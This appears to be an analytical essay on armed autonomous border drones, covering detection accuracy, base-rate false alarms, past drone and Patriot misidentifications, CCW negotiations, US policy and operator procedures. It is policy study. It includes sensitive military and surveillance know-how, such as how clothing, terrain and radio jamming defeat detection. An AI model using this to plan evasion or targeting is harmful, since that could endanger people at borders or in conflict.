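Drones detect people very well at low altitude. Sarmah and Ranjan (2026) reported near-total detection in flight tests from 16 to 25 metres up, in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*. A drone watching several kilometres of border would probably fly higher, where a person may cover only a few pixels. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), one standard detector performed half as well on drone images as on ground-level photographs.

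Researchers usually report average precision, a score that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, so it is not the percentage of people found. Ulmămei, D'Adamo and colleagues (2025), in *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery*, trained and tested detectors on more than 75,000 thermal images from ten sources. The detectors scored about 85% overall but about 28% on the people who appeared smallest in the images.

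Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*. Its 1,988 thermal images came from rescue and police operations and joint exercises, and the people in them were on average about ten pixels tall. The best detector scored 55%. Detectors trained only on other thermal datasets scored at most 31%.

Ten volunteers all did better than the best detector on those images, and experienced rescuers did only slightly better than beginners. The scoring may have favored the volunteers, because they only had to outline the person roughly. They took about ten seconds per image, compared with three milliseconds for the software.

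Performance drops further on unfamiliar terrain. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, set a detector's alarm threshold at one mountain location and then tried it at others, where it gave 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one public collection were exact copies of training images. A border force should therefore check whether a good test result came from software trained or tuned on images of the same place.

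Venkat and Anjali also describe a real search for a missing hiker. A detector that had found 84% of people in a standard test produced no useful lead from the search footage. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

In the researchers' own daytime flights with a colour camera, the software listed the 16 most likely spots in each frame. From 117 metres up, those spots included a person walking in red on bright gravel in up to 92% of frames, but only when the software cut each frame into 24 tiles and examined them separately. With the same setting, it found the walker in only 3.8% of frames from nine metres.

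The results were much worse for someone who kept still in earth-coloured clothes. From 60 metres and higher, that person was among the 16 spots in at most 7.5% of frames. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100% at 90 metres, but people who want to cross a border unseen are more likely to wear brown. The flights covered one site on two afternoons, with one or two people, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

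### Darkness, heat and weather

At night, most border drones use thermal cameras, which record the heat objects give off. *TriNetra* (2026), a study of combined colour and thermal surveillance, explains that colour cameras lose contrast in darkness, fog, smoke and rain, while thermal cameras remain useful. Thermal images can still blur or lose contrast.

Hot ground is a particular problem for thermal cameras because rocks in summer can be as warm as a human body. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) reports a roadside test of a thermal system for detecting deer. In mild, clear weather, the system was more than 95% accurate within 40 feet. Darkness made almost no difference to it, while ordinary cameras were less than 60% accurate at night. Above 90°F, the thermal system's accuracy fell to 75–80%, and heated rocks caused most of the extra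 false alarms. The test did not involve people or drones, but sun-warmed rock causes the same difficulty on a desert border.

Cold weather can hinder infrared detection as well as help it. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested infrared detectors on artificially degraded images and found that simulated snow and frost sharply reduced performance, while simulated fog did little harm.

Several of these tests were designed for search and rescue, where missing an injured person is worse than raising a false alarm. Ulmămei and colleagues pay particular attention to missed people, because a drone can go back and check a false alarm. Armed systems have different priorities, so a detector that suits a rescue team may be a poor choice for a sentry system.

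### A rifle or a shovel

The evidence on carried objects is more limited and comes from much closer range. Bacik, Hric and Perdukova (2025), in *Design of a Security Concept Utilizing BVLOS Flights and YOLO-Based Object Detection*, flew small drones two to five metres above the ground and filmed actors with a gas gun. They found no verified public collection of aerial images of armed people, so they made their own, starting with about 500 pictures.

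Counting people and guns together, their preferred detector found about 81% of them, and about 86% of its detections were right. Its confidence scores were noticeably lower for guns than for people, which the researchers attribute partly to the small size of guns and the small number of examples.

At longer range, the picture may contain too little detail to recognise a person or object. If a standing person 1.7 metres tall covers ten pixels, each pixel represents 17 centimetres. A rifle one metre long would be about six pixels long and less than one pixel thick, and so would a shovel of the same length. Software cannot recover details the camera never recorded, so the drone would have to fly closer or use a stronger lens.

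Weapon detectors for ordinary surveillance cameras are also unfinished. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector trained for the project because no public one was robust enough. The training images included phones, wallets and banknotes so that the detector would learn not to mistake them for weapons. Walking poles, tripods and farm tools would be more relevant on a mountain border.

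*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) comes closer to judging a threat, because it considers how a person is standing as well as what they are holding. But it leaves distinguishing threatening poses from harmless ones, and aggressors from victims, to future work. An armed border post would need to do both. A man pointing a gun at someone may be a robber or a border guard making an arrest.

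### Why most alarms on a migration route could be wrong

Even a very good classifier can give mostly false alarms if the people it is looking for are rare. In an invented example, a border drone detects 10,000 people on a migration route in a year, and 10 of them are about to attack someone. The classifier catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which are both generous rates given the research on weapons and poses. It would flag about 100 people who are not attackers and 9 or 10 who are.

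The system would flag 9.5 attackers on average, along with about 100 of the 9,990 other people, so only about 9% of the people it flagged would be attackers.

Now suppose an army uses a classifier with the same error rates to identify hostile people in a war zone, where they make up half of the 10,000 people detected.

| | Migration route | War zone |
|---|---|---|
| People detected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
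| People the classifier is looking for | 10 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged (95%) | 9.5 | 4,750 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of the others) | 99.9 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 99% |
| Share of all 10,000 people sorted correctly | 99% | 97% |

Suppose *p* is the share of people who are targets, *s* the share of targets that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags. The proportion of alarms that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, most alarms are false even if *f* is small.

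The last row of the table shows how misleading a claim of "99% accuracy" can be. The classifier's accuracy is slightly higher on the migration route because nearly everyone there is harmless and it flags almost no one. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the same route and would miss every attacker.

For 90% of alarms on the migration route to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 9,500, instead of one in 100. The border force could set the classifier to flag fewer people, but it would then probably miss more attackers. The border force would also need a great many test cases to show that the error rate was that low.

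The error rates would probably change as well. In a war zone, people who walk at night, avoid the road and hide from drones are often soldiers, so a classifier trained on data from there might treat this behaviour as a sign of hostility. Migrants do the same things to avoid the border police, so the classifier could wrongly flag far more than 1% of them.

What counts as a target also differs between war and peacetime. Enemy troops can make up much of the traffic in a war zone, while very few people on a peacetime path pose an imminent threat. A test of how well software finds enemy soldiers does not measure how well it finds people who are about to attack.

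A classifier that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm can still be useful. Before an alarm, the chance that a given person on the route is about to attack is one in 1,000. After an alarm, it is about one in 11, or 9%. That is a good reason to look more closely at the person, but shooting them would be very hard to justify. There would be about two alarms a week, so the police might be able to check them all.

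### What drone crews saw in Uruzgan and Kabul

People also misread drone video. On February 21, 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone, working from an air base in Nevada, watched three vehicles on a main road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the vehicles were about seven miles from American and Afghan troops who were tracking insurgents.

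The Americans had some reason to expect an attack. The *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths" (2010) says intercepted messages described insurgents massing against the troops. The ground commander came to believe the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. *Stars and Stripes* reports that the special forces thought the convoy was trying to outflank them.

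Observers spotted two children near the vehicles, but the Predator crew led the commander to believe that only armed insurgents were inside. He ordered an airstrike, and US helicopters fired missiles at the convoy. The strike killed as many as 23 civilians, according to Article 36 (2022).

Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes them as shopkeepers, mechanics, students, people with medical appointments and men who hoped to find work in Iran. The crew had therefore mistaken a group that included labour migrants for an attacking force.

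According to a summary of the official findings by DVIDS, the US military's media service, the commander waited several hours before the attack, and during that time the drone crew ignored or played down information that did not fit the idea of an attacking force. The radio record suggests that the troops also wanted to find a target. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the soldier directing the aircraft as saying that they needed "PID", or positive identification, "to start dropping".

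Eleven years later, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general's summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), says US personnel had observed a car and the people using it for eight hours. They concluded from its movements and from intelligence reports that it posed an imminent threat to US forces at the airport. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the operators believed the car contained Islamic State fighters and explosives.

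The targeted car posed no threat. Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of more attacks. The inspector general found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The personnel had also misjudged who was in the target area.

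In both cases, the observers were right that people were there but misjudged what those people intended. As they kept watching, they interpreted more of what they saw to fit the same mistake. Better video might have shown the children more clearly, but a crew could not have learned from it why a family was travelling before dawn or why a man had stopped at a particular house.

Software might have helped in Uruzgan if it had counted the children and sent the result straight to the ground commander. But if it had started by assuming the convoy was hostile, it could have repeated the crew's mistake. The two strikes are well known because they went wrong, so they do not show how often drone crews make such errors.

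### The laser shots near El Paso

Two mistakes near the Texas border in February 2026 involved objects in the air. In the first, the US border agency CBP fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the target was a party balloon mistaken for a cartel drone. The shot did not hit a target, according to an Associated Press account carried by KIOS, *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBP had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso for several hours.

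About two weeks later, on February 25, the military shot down one of CBP's own drones near Fort Hancock (Reuters, on the website of the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). Officials described the drone as "seemingly threatening" (Funk and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). Congressional aides called the shooting an accident (Reuters, in Arab News, *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say*, 2026). The drone was small and the weapon was a LOCUST laser, according to The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026).

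The balloon was misidentified, and a sharper camera might have prevented that error. At Fort Hancock, the military was right that it had found a drone but wrong about whose it was. To prevent that error, CBP needed to tell the Pentagon that its own drone would be there, and CBS News says it had not.

The army's new laser brought down 11 drones after it entered service in August, but that count does not show how often its operators identify their targets correctly.

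### What better checks cost

A second sensor helps most when it fails under different conditions from the first. A colour camera can show a uniform that a thermal camera misses, while a thermal camera still works when it is too dark for a colour camera. *TriNetra* describes software that adjusts how much weight it gives the thermal image. When researchers deliberately degraded that image, the software's average precision was 43.6%, compared with 29.2% when it used all the thermal information. The drone must carry both cameras and use extra processing power to align their images.

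A second check can use pictures from the same camera. Venkat and Anjali sent small cut-outs from the drone's pictures to a larger model on the ground. This raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7%, but they could not show that it reduced false alarms. It also needed about 2.5 megabits per second of radio capacity for each drone, which could be hard to provide in a remote valley or under jamming.

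A second classifier is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. On the invented migration route, a second classifier with the same error rates but completely independent errors would raise the share of correct alarms from 9% to about 90%, though it would miss some attackers the first had caught. But if a walking pole looks like a rifle to both classifiers, the second will confirm the error. If the second classifier confirmed half of the first's false alarms, only about 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

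Longer observation can show where people came from, whether they put down what they are carrying and whether children are with them. But it drains the battery, and a drone circling one group cannot search elsewhere. In *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, researchers paused the flight each time the thermal camera found an animal to identify it with a zoom camera. They planned for about 25 minutes of flying per battery, although the manufacturer advertised 41.

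Slower flight can also reveal people under trees. Venkat and Anjali cite an earlier project that combined thermal images from many positions and found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert. That drone flew at about one metre per second and covered roughly six hectares in eight flights, which is far too slow for routine patrols of a long border. After the mistaken strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul, a commander should also ask someone to look for evidence against the suspected threat while the drone keeps watching.

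A challenge by loudspeaker gives the operator new evidence, because people may stop, answer or raise their hands. It also reveals that someone is watching and may give real attackers time to take cover. A frightened family and smugglers might both run, so running away is weak evidence of whether someone is dangerous. To be heard, the operator may have to fly the drone lower or put speakers along the path.

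A ground patrol can ask questions, look inside a bag and see whether the long object is a shovel. Of these checks, only a patrol can also end the encounter with an arrest. But it takes time to arrive, costs far more than a camera and exposes officers to the danger the drone was supposed to spare them. If the people are armed, officers in the open may need someone to fire in their defence, so the patrol should approach from cover where it can.

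A border post can run the easiest checks first and send a patrol only if the case remains unclear. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an invented case beside a demilitarised zone in which an AI assistant lacks information and recommends sending a drone for a closer look. This is a sensible use for an uncertain classifier because a mistaken recommendation leads only to an unnecessary flight.

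### The three figures on the thermal screen

In the encounter, the label "person" is probably right because three warm figures are walking together. The picture does not show whether the long object is a weapon. If the figures are only about ten pixels tall, the operator should bring the drone closer before getting a guess from the software or a colleague.

A closer view might show whether the object is a rifle, but not, by itself, what the three people intend. In the peacetime version, most people on the path are migrants or smugglers, so an alarm that one of them is about to attack would probably be false unless the operator could also see someone aiming at a person. In the front-line version, an alarm that they are enemy soldiers would be more believable, but villagers live nearby and would look much like soldiers on the thermal camera.

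In the ceasefire version, the operator could watch the three people for another hour without learning whether they were defectors or infiltrators. He would probably learn more from the post's usual warning broadcast, especially if one of them answered.

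## What a human must do before the drone fires

After an alert, a drone operator may see warm figures on his screen and an object he cannot identify. His actions before the drone fires are therefore the main safeguard against a mistake. No treaty in force requires a person to approve every shot. Several newer texts address the human role, but their standards differ and most are not legally binding.

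### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. On the night of September 4, 2026, the convention's 128 states parties agreed on the basic elements of a possible future instrument, according to Italy's disarmament mission (2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, presented the result the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements require "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. They also specify how people exercise that control and judgement, and list measures for doing so.

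The order of the words was a compromise. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted in December, used the older phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final week, Israel told the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that this phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a running system. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, choose its settings and decide to switch it on. Greece accepted the new order because it thought the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

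Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how it understood the definition of these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A gun turret with an out-of-the-loop mode would therefore seem to count even if its owner never used that mode. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked and a category within which the machine picks targets. An operator who marks the three figures and orders the gun to engage them has chosen the targets, whereas an order to engage "armed people on the path" leaves the gun to select them.

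Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists several practical measures in the draft that delegates debated, including a responsible chain of command and limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements. The draft would allow only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission, and would require that people be able to deactivate it. The ICRC pointed out in the debate that the draft set no figures for any of these limits. An army could therefore let a weapon operate for twelve hours along forty kilometres of border and still claim to have limited it.

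The final version is weaker than the draft in other ways. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the text lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts also affect the requirement of control, because it is hard to exercise judgement over a gun whose behaviour nobody can predict. However, the chair said that people must still be able to understand how such a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

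None of this is binding law. During the final week, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty and they had no mandate to negotiate one, according to another United Nations transcript. The review conference in November then gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Even if the elements became a treaty unchanged, they would not govern a police post in peacetime, because they concern armed conflict.

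### Whether control has to be constant

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the paragraph on mission settings as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, within limits that a person authorised earlier.

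Canada said that human control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because an air-defence operator may have only seconds to do so. Bangladesh, however, worried that accepting indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

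Türkiye is probably right that the text does not require constant control. Even the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but added that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. An officer who switches on a gun at dusk and leaves it until dawn cannot control its effects in this way, because he does not know the circumstances of each attack.

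The self-protection that Türkiye mentions also needs a limit at a border. In peacetime, a drone may evade gunfire, but it may not shoot at a person to avoid being destroyed.

### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

The United States has had a rule on the human role since 2012. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not always have to approve each shot; for some weapons, a commander might exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to switch them on.

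The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers check whether the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

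Some weapons do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects, not people. Another covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected and that have no autonomous mode. An American version of the Super aEgis II would therefore need the review even if soldiers always fired it by hand. The rule is sensible because an outside observer cannot see which mode a turret is in.

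The directive is an internal Defense Department policy that binds the US armed forces, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It does not bind the Border Patrol, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. If the Border Patrol ever armed its drones, they would be subject to its own use-of-force policy but not to the three-official review.

### The stricter standards of the Red Cross and Brehm

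In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes adding two rules to the Geneva text. The first would ban autonomous weapons that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost how the Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time the weapon finds it.

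The ICRC also warns that if states develop autonomous weapons to target people in war, police forces may end up using them. That is easy to imagine at a border, where soldiers and police often share equipment. The ICRC's position is influential among lawyers but binds states only where it restates existing law.

Brehm proposes two standards. A human must be personally involved in every use of force outside hostilities, and must actively control each attack during hostilities. These standards fit a border post best because they cover both peace and war. At an armed police post, the first means a human in the loop. The second might allow an officer to let a gun fire several times at one trench while he watches. Both standards are a scholar's conclusions, not treaty rules. Their legal basis is much firmer for peacetime, when every shot requires an imminent threat.

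### A procedure for the operator

An "approve" button alone is not enough for a post to meet Brehm's peacetime standard. The operator should see live video without the software's boxes and labels, at least at first, and the screen should show how old the picture is. The operator also needs a view of the surroundings, since a narrow zoom could hide a child ten metres away.

The operator must know which rules on lethal force are in effect and where friendly patrols are. The laser crew at Fort Hancock shot down a friendly drone because nobody had given them that kind of information. The operator should also know how often the software's alarms have been wrong at that post in similar weather, and whether the people on the screen have had a chance to hear a warning.

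The operator must then be able to act on what he learns, so he needs a loudspeaker, a patrol he can send and a way to move the drone. If the only choices on his screen are "fire" and "ignore", the designers have already ruled out those other responses. The gun must also stop at once when he releases the trigger.

The power to override should mainly be a power to stop a shot. The commander should have it, and so should anyone at the post who notices a mistake. Nobody should be able to make the gun fire over the objection of the operator watching the target. The UN's Basic Principles already protect police officers who refuse an unlawful order to shoot, and an operator at a screen needs the same protection. Software could also block a shot, for example when it detects raised hands, but a person must be able to overrule it if someone's life is in danger, because an attacker could otherwise disable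 the gun by raising an arm.

On a footpath there is usually enough time for all this. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 214 seconds to cover 300 metres. The table shows one way to use that time. Its figures are invented, and a post would have to measure its own.

| Step | Time needed | Total time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the video, check that it is live | 15 s | 15 s | 279 m |
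| Look at each person and what they are doing | 30 s | 45 s | 237 m |
| Move the drone closer and look again | 45 s | 90 s | 174 m |
| Broadcast a warning and watch the response | 40 s | 130 s | 118 m |
| Ask a second person to check; alert the patrol | 30 s | 160 s | 76 m |
| Decide | 15 s | 175 s | 55 m |

The operator would still have 39 seconds. If the sensors found the group at 2.2 kilometres, the stated night range of the Super aEgis II, he would have 26 minutes.

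If the three people ran at four metres a second, they would reach the post in 75 seconds, and the operator would have to broadcast the warning first and skip some of the other steps. But reaching the post is not an attack, and if they arrived without threatening anyone, the police would still have no right to shoot them.

A rifle shortens the time to respond more than running does, because a man who aims at a patrol from 300 metres could kill someone within a second or two. Supporters of automatic guns could fairly say that no operator will always react in time. But in that time the gun's software would have to identify the object as a rifle and determine that the man was aiming it at a person, which are the judgements current software makes least reliably. Moving the patrol behind cover would protect it without relying on those judgements.

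### When seconds do matter

Speed is a much better argument for automatic fire at incoming drones, and Singapore's air-defence example is persuasive here. A small attack drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, and several may arrive at once. An operator who had to open a video and consult a colleague for each one would probably lose the post.

A mistake also usually does less harm, because a small drone carries nobody. A person can still decide when the automatic mode is on, which part of the sky it covers and how large and fast an object must be before the gun fires. That person should switch the mode off when a helicopter is due. The gun should also have a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the footpath, so that nobody can make an anti-drone gun fire automatically at people by changing a setting.

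The safest automatic defences are therefore those that cannot hit a person by mistake, and large air-defence missiles do not meet that condition.

### How the Patriot crews came to trust their computers

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal was apparently not working, and the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another Patriot strike killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

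In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The system had successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles it fired at, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Board criticised the system's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software.

Attackers are also very rare on the migration route, so the imbalance there is similar. Humans were involved in operating the Patriot, but their training and the short time made it difficult to question the computer's output. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is called automation bias.

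### What makes an approval nominal

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew a great deal. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, and no lives depended on their answers. Even so, a border force that gives its guards half a day of training and tells them the new software is excellent may encourage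 them to rely on it too much.

Workload can weaken a check even when the reviewer is sceptical. Yuval Abraham's 2024 report *'Lavender'*, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza for suspected membership of armed groups. Six unnamed intelligence officers said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

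The Israeli military disputed this account. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct. If the sources are right, checking that a target was a man could have caught very few of the errors, since a wrongly listed man would pass. A reviewer needs both enough time for each case and a question whose answer could change the decision.

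The value of an operator's review depends on the evidence he sees. If the software mistakes a walking pole for a rifle in a blurred picture, and the operator sees the same picture labelled "rifle, 93%", he will probably see a rifle too, and his agreement adds almost nothing. Operators of Israel's Sees-Fires system must verify a target through the gun station's own camera. This gives them a second view, though a similar camera may fail in the same darkness or fog.

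The invented migration route shows how much the quality of the review matters. In a year, its classifier raised about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alarms approves 10 of them, and one who rejects only 60% approves 40. If both reviewers approve all the true alarms, about half of the first reviewer's approvals are right, compared with about a fifth of the second's.

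Even the careful reviewer would misjudge 10 people a year. That may be acceptable if approval only sends a patrol, but it would be terrible if approval fired a gun. Approving an alarm and approving a shot should therefore be separate decisions, and approving a shot should require additional evidence.

Commanders can check whether operators are actually reviewing the alarms. The operator could write down what he sees before the software shows its label, so that the label cannot influence his first impression. Supervisors could also insert alarms they know to be false, much as airports test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The log can also be checked for operators who approve nearly every alarm on a route where only 9% are right, because they are not reviewing them.

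### When the radio link fails

A human cannot approve anything if the drone's picture or the human's command does not get through. Mountains can block the drone's radio link, and an enemy can jam it, so the designers must decide beforehand what the drone will do if the link fails.

When an armed drone loses its link to the operator, the simplest choice is to hold fire and circle until the link returns. This keeps it near where the operator last needed it, but drains its battery and may give an opponent time to shoot it down. It can instead fly home, which saves the drone but leaves that stretch of border unwatched. Smugglers who learned this could jam the link whenever they wanted to cross. If the drone has also lost satellite navigation, it might fly over the neighbour's territory on its way home.

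A drone that loses its radio link can avoid a gap in coverage by continuing alone. For an unarmed drone, that may be the best option, since it can keep filming and deliver the pictures later. But if an armed drone goes on selecting targets, the radio fault has taken the human out of the loop. Nobody could deactivate the drone, although the Geneva draft included deactivation among its measures. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing their link.

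The case is harder when the link fails just after the operator approves a shot. In ten seconds, a walking person can move 14 metres, put down a rifle or be joined by a child. An approval should therefore expire within a few seconds, after which the drone should not fire unless the operator approves the shot again.

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, is a strong argument against depending on remote control. *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack* (Bergman and Kingsley, The New York Times, 2023) reports that Hamas drones disabled communication stations and surveillance towers along the Gaza border and destroyed remote-controlled machine guns. Officers in control rooms could no longer see parts of the fence, and fighters broke through it at many points. Armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel that day.

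Letting the guns fire without the control room, as a supporter of autonomy might propose, would have helped only where a gun and its sensors still worked, and the drones had hit those as well as the communications. Automatic fire would also have endangered the roughly 250 hostages whom the attackers took back across the same border a little later, because a target profile that fitted anyone near the fence would have fitted them too.

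The attack is strong evidence against leaving a border to cameras and remote guns with too few soldiers nearby. Israel could have reduced that danger without letting the guns fire on their own, for example by burying cables, building spare control rooms and keeping troops close enough to respond. These measures cost money and put soldiers at risk, which remote guns were supposed to avoid. A state unwilling to pay for them should not rely on the remote system to stop a major attack.

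### The operator's decision about the three people

In the peacetime version, the operator has time to work through all the steps in the table. If one of the three people aimed a rifle at an officer, the operator could shorten the procedure, but he would still have to see the threat himself and could not rely on a red box around the man.

In the front-line version, the operator might spend the first two minutes checking whether the three people are soldiers. If he gets good evidence that they are, he can mark them as the target and fire while he watches. He should not enter "people on the path" as a target and turn to another screen, because the next group might be villagers.

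During a ceasefire, a second person should check every shot before the drone fires, since a mistake could restart the war. The commander should keep the gun's automatic modes locked, even if the other side is jamming the radio.

If the drone's picture froze in any of the three versions, the gun at the post might still work, but the operator must not fire at the last position on his screen. After 30 seconds, the group could be 42 metres away, and somebody else could be standing where they were. He would have to find the group again with the gun's own camera or wait for the patrol.

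## Approving the system and answering for a death

Before an operator sees anyone on his screen, other people have chosen the gun, tested the software and written his orders, possibly years earlier. Those decisions determine much of what he can do, so if he kills someone, investigators must examine them as well as the shot.

### Legal authority to arm a drone

An agency that wants to arm a border drone first needs a law that allows it, because permission to use drones for surveillance does not cover arming them.

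American law restricts armed drones but does not ban them completely. A 2018 statute prohibits flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000. In 2015, North Dakota barred its police from putting lethal weapons on drones. The bill's sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, but legislators narrowed the bill, so it allowed drones with Tasers. A state law like this does not control federal border agents.

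In a 2010 planning document, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) mentioned fitting its Predator drones with "non-lethal weapons" to immobilise people or vehicles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published the document. CBP said in 2013 that it had no plans to arm the drones.

In July 2016, Dallas police killed Micah Johnson, a barricaded gunman who had killed five officers, with a pound of explosive attached to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, argues that a police robot should become less lethal as it becomes more autonomous. He thinks a remotely controlled or semi-autonomous machine may reasonably use deadly force when it patrols with a human partner, but an autonomous one should not carry a weapon designed only to kill.

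The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* proposes a much stricter policy. CBP would add a chapter to its use-of-force policy covering every mobile surveillance device, from small drones to robot dogs. No force by such a device could count as "reasonable", even if an agent fully controlled it. The ban would cover bullets, pepper spray and blows from a robot's leg. The devices could still drop water or medical supplies and connect people to an agent by video or audio.

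The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is a poor model for border work because it assumes the robot is facing enemy combatants. The Federation also claims that a killing on a routine patrol would not violate the directive as long as a human had "meaningful control". The directive does not use that phrase, and complying with the directive would not make an unlawful killing lawful. But the Federation is right that a battlefield policy gives border agents little guidance on civilians.

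A total ban on arming the drones is easy to check, because any weapon an inspector finds on a drone is a violation, whatever mode the drone was in. But the ban would also prevent agents from using an armed drone against someone who was shooting people and whom nobody else could reach.

The proposal also has a gap because it covers only mobile devices. A drone could send someone's position to a fixed gun, which could then fire without breaking the rule. The post in the invented encounter works this way. The ban would need to cover any weapon that relies on the drone. Another clause forbids using a device to threaten people with arrest, which might prevent an operator from announcing through the drone that a patrol was coming. Such an announcement could persuade people to stop without force.

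### The AI Act and its military exemption

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, software that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in border control is "high-risk", except when it verifies travel documents. A border drone that labels figures "person" would normally fall into this category. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They require the developer to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The agency using the system must assign trained people to oversee it.

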